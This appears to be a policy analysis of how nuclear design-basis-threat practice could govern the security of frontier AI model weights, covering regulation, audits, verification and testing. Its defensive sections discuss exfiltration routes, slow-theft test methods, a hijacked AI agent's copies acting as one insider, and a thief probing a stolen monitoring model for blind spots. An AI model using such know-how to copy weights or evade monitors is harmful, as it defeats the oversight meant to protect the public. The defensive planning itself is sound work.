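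Supplier countries can narrow these differences by attaching conditions to exports. A country that wants nuclear material from the United States has to promise adequate physical protection, and American officials may visit to check. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office reported that sites met IAEA guidelines on about half of 55 such visits between 1994 and 2010. The United States could attach similar conditions to model weights, but this record suggests that it would also have to inspect the sites.

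Uneven standards are a bigger problem for weights than for nuclear material, because every site with a usable copy holds the whole asset. If one country requires SL4 and another accepts SL2 for the same model, a thief can steal the copy in the second country.

### Copies in other countries

American developers' models already run abroad. Amazon announced in 2025 that it could process requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 entirely within Japan or entirely within Australia. Microsoft lists Sweden among the places where its customers can run OpenAI's models. The machines in these countries need the weights to answer requests. Google also sells a version of Gemini that runs in a customer's own data centre, and in 2025 it named Singaporean government agencies among the users.

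These arrangements split responsibility in ways that a reactor licence doesn't. In the Japanese case, Anthropic owns the model, Amazon runs the data centres, and Japanese police would respond to a break-in. A US regulator could give orders to both companies, but its inspectors would need Japan's consent to enter the buildings. Local staff would generally be ineligible for US security clearances.

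The simplest solution would be to bar developers from sending a copy of the weights to any site, at home or abroad, that falls short of their home country's standard. Governments could enforce this through export law. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to send the most capable closed weights to many countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department's 18-day restriction on two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that the government can still act quickly, but a standard would be better than a sudden ban because companies could plan around it.

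Developers would lose some sales under such a rule, because many foreign customers want their data to stay in their own country. Host governments could object to American inspectors, or demand access to the machines under their own laws. Agreements with close allies could probably settle most of these disputes, since both sides want the model to be available and neither wants a third country to steal it.

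### When a delay costs the lead

Competition can discourage security even within one country. Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to finish similar models, and each can either launch immediately or first spend several months on better protection. If they launch at the same time, each earns $5 billion. If one launches earlier, it earns $8 billion and the other $2 billion. Better protection cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. A theft costs the developer $4 billion and everyone else $40 billion.

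These figures are invented. The table shows each developer's profit after subtracting its expected loss from theft.

| | A's profit | B's profit | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve security first | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion | $4 billion |
| A launches at once, B waits | $7.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $10 billion |
| A waits, B launches at once | $1.8 billion | $7.2 billion | $10 billion |
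| Both launch at once | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $16 billion |

Whatever B does, A earns more by launching at once, and the same is true for B. So both launch, although each would have earned $0.6 billion more if both had waited. A rule that made them both wait would raise their profits and cut the expected harm to others by three-quarters. A company might therefore sincerely ask for a regulation that it wouldn't follow alone.

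A developer's interest in keeping its own secrets could be strong enough to change the result. Waiting pays when:

cut in the chance of theft × developer's own loss > profit given up by launching later

In the example, the left side is 0.15 × $4 billion, or $0.6 billion, and the right side is $3 billion. The developer would wait voluntarily only if a theft would cost it more than $20 billion. A leading lab might well lose that much if a competitor sold its model cheaply, but probably not if a foreign intelligence service used the model in secret. The problem arises only with measures that cause delay. A developer has little competitive reason to avoid watermarks or a shorter list of authorised users.

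Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also raise standards. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He accepts that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real".

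Amodei's mechanism works only if outsiders can see the practice. A recruit can compare two companies' published policies, but not how well they limit outgoing data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine protection against model theft, among other risks. It defines four levels of assurance and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Even so, audits could let customers and recruits reward good security, especially if every auditor tested against the same attacker.

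### What the rules in force require

The European Union comes closest to requiring a threat description. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, which gives the EU some leverage over American labs.

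The accompanying code of practice explains how to comply. A company that signs it must define a "security goal" that names the threat actors its protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the company expects, and reflect what the company's models can do now and are likely to be able to do later. The code also calls for a register of every device and location that stores the weights, which would be useful when copies are spread across several countries.

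In effect, each signatory writes its own threat description. The code gives no headcount, budget or skill level for the attacker, so two developers with equally dangerous models could prepare for very different attackers. It doesn't explicitly require developers to prepare for an attack by a state. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act another way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

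Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Each company decides which attackers to plan for. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than the idle reactor loses in a day.

New York and Illinois have followed with similar legislation. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress turn these state rules into a national framework and then override the states. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that Congress could override working state laws years before the federal replacement was ready. Khan also points out that the state laws, the EU code and companies' voluntary commitments use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. Combining them would not automatically produce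 a single threat for companies to defend against.

No federal law sets a security standard for frontier weights. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and no layer specifically covers weight theft. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

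The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, has no statutory authority. *After Mythos* (Rosen and Covino) recommends that Congress give it this authority and at least $84 million a year. The NRC's annual budget is more than ten times that.

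### What Washington might require next

Three frontier AI bills are now before Congress or circulating as drafts. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards.
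- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent testers, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act resembles nuclear licensing most closely, but its licence would come too late to prevent many thefts. A nuclear plant needs approval before its nuclear material arrives, whereas a company would apply for this licence only after the weights had existed for months. A regulator could enforce a weight-security standard in the same way only by licensing the data centre before training began.

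SAFE would apply earlier in a model's life, because it covers models that companies use only internally. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

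A policy proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows more openly from nuclear regulation. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check whether these safeguards protected models from theft and misuse. The scale would grade models as the nuclear system grades facilities, but it would not include a DBT, so examiners would still need a definition of the attackers the safeguards had to stop.

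Amodei's November essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Weight security is not one of the five headings, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, does include it. Under that proposal, developers would have to protect their whole development environment against internal and external threats, test their defences regularly, and give details to a government agency on request. The proposal includes states among the attackers but doesn't specify how strong a state attack a company should have to withstand. A pacing rule that slowed every leading developer at once could also give them time to improve security without losing ground to each other.

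Some campaigners don't want companies to draft these rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits. A month later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Companies' technical advice is hard to do without, but this dispute is a good reason to let someone else make the final choice of which attacker to plan for.

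### Four ways to enforce a standard

Mitch and colleagues at RAND sketched four ways to govern the security of frontier AI, and rated each on how secure it would make developers, how widely companies would comply and how much it would burden them.

| Approach | Who is covered | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | all developers of high-risk models | high | high | high |
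| Authorisation for federal use | developers that want federal business | medium | medium | medium |
| Industry-led certification | developers that volunteer | medium to low | medium to low | low |
| Self-regulation with government help | developers that volunteer | low | low | low |

None of these systems exists yet for frontier AI, so the ratings are judgements informed by interviews and experience in other industries. They are plausible, though a badly run government programme could easily score lower than a well-run industry one.

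Only the first approach could reliably impose one threat on every domestic lab. Developers would register their models, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan for approval. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect the developers and arrange for the government to attack their systems. It could suspend a company's operations if the company failed to fix its problems.

Authorisation for federal use would be easier to start because the government can set conditions for its own suppliers without a new law. But a company could avoid the standard by giving up federal contracts, and the government might have to keep the standard modest to attract enough suppliers. Industry certification would benefit from having engineers who run these systems help write the requirements. Its main weakness is that the companies most tempted to cut corners could decline to join.

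Federal policy is currently closest to the fourth approach, with voluntary commitments and some government help. This would be reasonable if theft mainly hurt the developer. Mitch and colleagues think government-led rules may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm to society. The invented payoff table also supports government-led rules, because neither company can trust the other to wait, and a voluntary scheme doesn't require either to do so.

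### When the rival is abroad

A national rule can't make a foreign competitor wait, which is the most serious objection to a strict American standard. If B in the payoff table were a Chinese company outside the rule, A would earn $1.8 billion and B $7.2 billion. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House made a similar case against regulation in general in its July 2025 AI plan, describing AI as a race the United States would win by leaving companies alone.

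But the foreign competitor may also be the thief, or may benefit from a theft by its government. A delay costs the country a few months of its lead, while a successful theft can wipe out the whole lead at once. If keeping the lead is the only goal, the longest delay worth accepting is:

length of the lead × cut in the chance of theft

Rosen and Covino estimate that China is roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. With a lead of 7.5 months, cutting the chance of theft from 20% to 5% justifies a delay of about five weeks, and cutting it from 60% to 20% justifies three months. A long delay for a small improvement would not be worthwhile, so the objection is partly right, but it is a better argument for choosing measures carefully than for having no standard.

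A foreign rival can also make protection less valuable by publishing a comparable model. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anyone could download its weights, and an American security standard can't undo that release.

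The EU code already exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are publicly available. This avoids pointless spending on security, provided the regulator compares the models' dangerous capabilities as well as their overall ability.

A national standard would still protect models that are ahead of anything published, along with the research behind them. Open-weight models have tended to catch up within months, so the benefit for any one model may be brief, but a leading lab usually has another model ahead of them by then. A rival government may also have models that haven't been published. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous foreign model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to China's military.

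American companies can publish their own weights too. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Amodei did not sign but said he opposed a ban. A nuclear licensee that has to guard its plutonium is not free to give it away, so nuclear security has no comparable gap. A threat standard for weights would need a companion rule on which models a developer may publish. Otherwise, it could require a company to protect a model from theft by a foreign state while still allowing the company to publish the weights, which would make them available to that state.

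### What states would have to check

An agreement between the United States and China could remove some of the pressure from foreign competition, but it would need more checking than nuclear security does. IAEA inspectors verify nuclear material, but they don't assess whether a country's guards could meet its DBT. An IAEA team reviews a country's physical protection only when that country invites it. Governments accept this partly because each has its own reasons to keep terrorists away from its plants.

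Rival states couldn't simply inspect each other's defences for model weights. The inspectors might work for the country most likely to steal the weights, and anyone who learned exactly how a data centre limits outgoing data would also learn what to attack. An inspector also couldn't confirm that a government had declared all its copies, because a copy could be on a hidden drive.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore concentrates on chips, which are harder to hide and which a state needs to use a model at scale. It considers three things that an agreement might have to verify:

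- **Where the chips are.** Inspectors could count them and install cameras straight away if governments let them in. Future chips might prove their location remotely by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but an attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the result.
- **Whether anyone is running a forbidden training run.** A data centre could keep a register of how it used its chips, and inspectors could repeat part of the work in a facility that both sides trusted. They could also connect small groups of chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with links too slow for large-scale training but fast enough to send out text.
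- **Whether a safety test used the right model.** Secure hardware could show that the weights under test were the same as those in use, without revealing them. Current chips may not withstand tampering by a state.

The slow links in the second method would also slow down anyone trying to copy the weights, so an agreement could use some of the same equipment for both purposes. Most of the methods still need years of development, but a security processor could be added to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. Interviews and whistleblower protection need no new hardware.

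Some agreements between states also depend on protecting weights. If two states promise to use a dangerous model only under supervision, they have to keep every copy inside data centres that inspectors can monitor. A stolen copy could be used without supervision, even if both governments had kept their promise. Each state would therefore have an interest in the other's security, and the two might share general security methods without revealing site details.

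A smaller agreement could start with incident reports. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up an AI incident hotline with China. If criminals stole a dangerous model, the victim's government could use the hotline to warn the other government without letting inspectors into a data centre. The hotline would help much less if the other government had ordered the theft.

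## Which parts of design basis practice carry over?

The table lists ten parts of nuclear design basis practice. A regulator could apply two of them to model weights almost unchanged and five with changes, but the other three fail.

| Part of the practice | Assumption it rests on | Verdict for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Named attacker | Someone can describe likely attackers well enough to design against them | Carries over |
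| One body sets the threat, another designs the protection | The authority knows more about attackers than the operator does, and gains nothing from a weak threat | Carries over |
| Graded protection | The harm from a loss is easy to measure and stays the same | Carries over if changed: grade by what the model can do |
| Insider assumptions | Few people have access, and their tasks are predictable | Carries over if changed: include hijacked accounts and AI agents |
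| Performance testing | A short mock attack resembles a real one | Carries over if changed: add quiet theft over months |
| Secrecy of details | An attacker who knew the details would bring just enough force to win | Carries over if changed: publish the attacker, hide the weaknesses |
| Periodic review | Attackers change slowly and the asset doesn't change | Carries over if changed: review when capabilities change |
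| Accounting | A theft leaves the owner with less | Fails |
| Recovery | Taking the material back ends the danger | Fails |
| Exclusion of states | The armed forces will stop or deter them | Fails |

### Naming the attacker

A lab still needs a threat description, though the differences between plutonium and weights affect what it should contain. RAND's categories show that such a description can specify the attackers' headcount, time limit and budget. These figures are expert judgements and could be wrong, but without them each company decides for itself which attackers to prepare for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers promise to protect their weights against cybercriminals and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

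A common vocabulary for describing attackers would help an authority write a DBT. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in companies' safety policies and proposes one system for classifying them. It is meant for decisions about releasing open-weight models, but a DBT could use the same terms.

An AI company should not choose which attackers it must defend against, partly because it lacks the classified intelligence that governments have and partly because it has an interest in choosing weak ones. The commentary *AI companies aren't planning to secure* notes that Anthropic changed its security standard at the last minute to exclude insiders with access to its weights, and presumes that the company could not meet the original standard. That explanation is a guess, but if an outside authority had set the threat,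 Anthropic would have had to ask for the change and give its reasons.

The company should still design the protection, because its engineers know how the systems work and which restrictions would stop research.

### What to publish

The NRC has a good reason to hide the number of attackers a plant must defeat, because a terrorist group that knew the number could send more.

A state gains much less from reading that a lab has prepared for an attack by 100 people with $10 million. It may learn that a larger attack would have a better chance, but it would still have to find a way in. Publishing the figures would let customers and lawmakers compare companies, which they cannot do with American nuclear plants. Some defences can be public too, such as a cable that carries very little data, because knowing about the cable does not let a thief send data any faster.

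Labs should keep quiet about unrepaired flaws, alarm thresholds and the names of people who can copy weights. Inspectors would still need to see all of this. *AI Security Priorities* recommends cleared assessors and strict data handling, so that a company can't cite trade secrets to limit an inspection.

### Grading models and counting insiders

An authority could grade a model by asking what a thief could do with it that they couldn't do with any model available for download. Testers would have to remove the safeguards first and give the model the best tools available, since a thief would do the same.

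Some tests will be inconclusive. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recounts that, even after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. When tests are inconclusive, the higher grade is the safer default, because the lab can relax its protection after further tests.

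The insider part of a threat description also needs more detail than the nuclear version. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* points out that many outsiders can hack an insider, so a lab that is vulnerable to its own staff is also vulnerable to those outsiders. This is true even if every employee is loyal. The description should therefore give one number for willing insiders and another for accounts that an attacker controls without the owner's knowledge. It should count all copies of an AI model as one insider, because the same hidden instruction might redirect every copy.

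### Reviewing the threat when models change

Scheduled reviews are not enough when AI abilities grow quickly. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, labs would review the risk rating of each job once a year, or sooner if the job's duties or access changed. If AI abilities double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual reviews. A researcher's job can become much more sensitive in that time, with no change in duties, because the model has become more dangerous.

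A review should therefore start when a model passes a capability test, or when attackers gain a new tool. The regulator should also keep an annual review in case nobody runs the test.

News from outside the lab can also make a review urgent. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. It also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. A thief could collect encrypted weights for the same purpose, so a lab that learns of a weakness in its encryption has to consider old backups and lost drives as well as the files it uses today.

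Ideally, someone from the regulator would be on site when a new model's test results come in. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating reactor, and *AI Security Priorities* suggests this programme as a model for continuously assessing AI companies.

### Testing for a quiet theft

A mock raid on a nuclear plant is short, but a realistic test of weight security could take months. For example, testers with an employee's login could move a decoy file out in small, irregular pieces over six months, pausing whenever they thought someone might be watching. The test would measure how much data left before the security team noticed.

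Slow tests provide little evidence per year. If a lab ran 20 slow test thefts in a year and caught them all, it could still be missing up to 14% of such thefts, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139). Running the tests in parallel saves time, but a team that discovers one will probably search harder and find others.

Testers can get more results by planting records of an invented theft in a copy of last year's logs and asking the lab's analysts to find it. They could repeat this hundreds of times. It would test whether the analysts recognise a theft in the records, but not whether an intruder could get the data out or erase the evidence.

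Imitating the attacker's skill is harder than imitating the attacker's patience. According to *AI Security Priorities*, companies can buy tests that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but no commercial team can fully imitate OC5. The paper proposes handing testers some of what a top state would already have:

- the credentials of real employees
- network access that stands in for an unknown software flaw
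- entry to the building
- full technical knowledge of the system.

This would save testers years of work, though they would still lack a state's expertise. The paper also recommends that the rules specify how many person-years and how much money a test needs, because a lab could otherwise hire a small team, forbid the team's best methods and declare itself secure. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, as the paper discloses. The proposal is still sensible, and government testers could run the tests instead.

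### Planning for a theft that nobody noticed

Accounting fails because a register of copies can still balance after a theft, and recovery fails because a seized copy may not be the only stolen one. A lab could instead plan on the assumption that some thefts will succeed undetected.

Every six months, for example, the security team could pick a past date, assume that someone copied the weights that day without leaving a trace, and work out which defences depend on the thief not having the model. If the lab uses the model to watch its network for intruders, the thief could practise against a private copy until they found behaviour that the model ignored. The lab could remove this advantage by switching to a different monitoring model.

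The team could also use its own copy of the model to search for software flaws that the stolen copy might exploit, and report them to the software's makers. When the authority next revised the design basis threat, it would assume that the attacker had the model.

These precautions cost money even if no theft has happened. A lab can compare the cost with:

chance of an unseen theft × damage the precaution would prevent

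If the chance is 5% and a new monitoring model would prevent $200 million of damage, the lab should be willing to spend up to $10 million on it.

Excluding states from the design basis threat fails for a different reason, because no army guards the lab's network. The exclusion could be replaced with a split in which the company is responsible for defending against OC4 operations and the government against OC5, but only if the government explicitly accepted its part.

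### How the SL5 draft sets its controls

Thiergart and colleagues combine a named attacker with a long list of required measures. They took the list's structure from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US standards institute NIST. Many of the catalogue's entries contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. The entry on dual authorisation, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions, and the organisation specifies which actions.

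An overlay adapts the catalogue to a purpose by filling in some of its blanks and adding guidance. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues does this for 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security. Organisations that already use the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. Later versions are supposed to add more controls by building on an existing Defense Department baseline.

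Some design basis practices carry over to protecting model weights. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force plans to clarify the threat before identifying gaps in existing security and developing ways to fill them. Thiergart and colleagues also tie construction rules to the threat. They base the rules on those for US intelligence facilities, and which ones apply depends on whether the lab is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and theft of research. Similarly, the draft specifies the result the egress limit must achieve and lets the lab choose the number.

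Elsewhere, the draft prescribes the measure itself:

- Shielded racks have to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power.
- Each network link between sites needs two encryption devices from different suppliers.
- Every entrance to a Red Zone needs a pair of interlocking doors.
- Staff have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is out in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked away.

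Exact requirements make sense for things a lab has to order years ahead. A manufacturer can build a 100-decibel rack, but not one that is "secure against a foreign intelligence service". Inspectors can also check exact requirements quickly. But a lab could meet all 43 requirements and still lose its weights in a way that none of them covers. The draft contains no test of whether the whole system would defeat its attacker.

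The draft also leaves important decisions to the lab. The lab chooses the capability thresholds that bring a model under the standard, and its own chief security officer or site manager certifies the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The catalogue's entry on exfiltration requires tests of whether data can get out, but the draft leaves their frequency blank, so a lab could fill in "every five years".

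NIST is developing its own overlays for AI, which will cover model weights and other components. An authority could use such controls as a minimum and add a DBT to test whether they are enough.

### A threat statement for one developer

Imagine a developer with 600 staff and an unreleased model that can carry out hacking tasks lasting several days. No open-weight model comes close. The weights take up two terabytes, and the developer uses the model only for its own research. An authority might give it this statement:

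| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A standard operation by a leading cyber state, comparable to 100 people with $10 million. They have the best publicly available AI tools, one software flaw unknown to its maker, and a full plan of the developer's network. |
| Inside help | One willing employee or contractor at any level of access. The attacker also controls ten other staff accounts and can redirect every copy of one AI agent. |
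| Time | One year in total. The attacker may copy slowly, stop and resume. |
| Assets | The model's weights in every usable form, including compressed versions, backups and intermediate copies from training. Encrypted copies count if the attacker might later get the key. |
| Exclusions | Military attack, OC5 operations, distillation and theft of algorithmic insights. Separate rules cover the last two. |
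| Government's share | Defend against OC5 operations, warn of planned thefts, check key staff against intelligence files and run an unannounced test every year. |
| Required result | At most a 5% chance that such an operation obtains a working copy. |
| Review triggers | The model passes a higher capability test, attackers gain better AI tools, someone steals weights from any developer, a flaw appears in the encryption, or an open-weight model matches this one. At least once a year in any case. |

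The limit of one willing insider is a policy choice. If the limit were two, a thief and a dishonest approver could defeat many two-person rules, and the developer would have to rely much more on machines that neither could override. The 5% figure is also a choice about acceptable risk, and the authority should explain it publicly.

### Judging a design against the statement

Suppose the developer keeps the weights in one isolated enclave whose only outgoing line can physically carry at most 10 kilobits per second. This is enough to send ten pages of text a day to each of 3,600 people, so it would easily serve 600 staff, but it might be too little for large numbers of AI agents.

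An assessor can check this part of the design with arithmetic. A thief who used the line's full capacity for a year could take 39 gigabytes. Even compressed to a sixteenth of its size, the file would be 125 gigabytes, so the thief would have less than a third of it.

The conclusion depends on how far the thief can compress the weights. Stealing a copy would take 370 days at 50-fold compression, just over the limit, and 116 days at the 160-fold compression that Brown and colleagues tried without testing whether the model still worked.

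The assessor then has to consider other ways out. These estimates are invented:

| Route | Main evidence | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The slow line | Speed of the hardware, research on compression | 1% |
| A drive carried out of the building | Attempts by testers | 2% |
| A flaw or connection nobody knows about | Expert judgement | 2% to 20% |

If the attacker tries all three routes and their chances are independent, the overall chance of theft is between 4.9% and 22%:

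1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98) = 0.049

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80) = 0.224

The design passes at the low end and fails badly at the high end. The result depends almost entirely on the value in the last row, which nobody can measure directly.

The assessor can reduce this uncertainty by assuming that the unknown flaw exists. Testers would start each test with control of one component, such as the server that approves programs, and then try to reach the weights. If control of any single component is enough, the developer has to add another barrier. A design that passes could still fail if two components shared a flaw, so the assessor would also check whether any components run the same software or come from the same supplier.

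*AI Security Priorities* gives example deadlines for fixing the flaws that testers find, with two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for other high-priority ones, followed by another test. Attackers can exploit some flaws within hours, long before either deadline, so the developer might have to disconnect the affected system until the flaw is fixed.

Two assessors could still disagree about the same evidence, so the regulator could have separate teams judge the same design independently. If one team estimated a 4% chance of theft and the other 15%, the regulator would know not to treat either figure as precise. The paper also suggests studying whether companies with high scores have fewer security incidents. For weight theft, the results would be hard to interpret because some incidents go unnoticed.

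### The danger of preparing for yesterday's attacker

The most serious objection to a design basis threat is that companies will prepare for the attacker described in the document while real attackers change. A company that has spent heavily to pass the test also has a reason to oppose a new one. *AI Security Priorities* warns that compliance can become box-ticking, with organisations improving their scores instead of their defences.

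AI makes the problem worse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, finds that attackers can now work faster, on more parts of a system and with fewer resources. If AI lets 20 people do the work of 100, a threat statement that still assumes 100 people with 2024 skills describes a much weaker operation than a state could mount.

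A think-tank guide, IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, offers some support for the alternative of requiring broad protections without naming an attacker. It describes such protections as resilient to known and unknown threats, even as technology changes. Threat-based methods mainly help defenders understand how attackers work. An egress limit is a good example of a broad protection.

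Nobody can test whether protection is sufficient without deciding which attackers it has to stop. Suppose a lab hires five testers for two weeks and they fail to reach the weights. Their 10 person-weeks of effort is about 0.2% of the 5,200 that an OC4 operation of 100 people would put in over a year. If the lab has promised only "strong security", it can call the result a success, and nobody can show that it is wrong.

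A document that doesn't name an attacker still assumes one, because whoever wrote each control judged it strong enough against some attacker. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption devices between sites to meet level 3 of the federal standard FIPS 140-3. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the standard was not designed explicitly with state attackers in mind. A lab with only a checklist would have no reason to question the requirement. The SL5 draft names a state attacker, so its readers can see the mismatch, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether the devices are good enough or whether labs need equipment certified by the NSA.

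The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the statement current and not to rely on it alone. Mitch and colleagues propose that their strictest form of regulation combine prescribed measures with required outcomes, including protection against states. In each exercise, an authority could also let testers use one method that the statement doesn't mention. If the method worked, the developer would not automatically fail, but the authority would have to add the method to the statement or explain why it hadn't.
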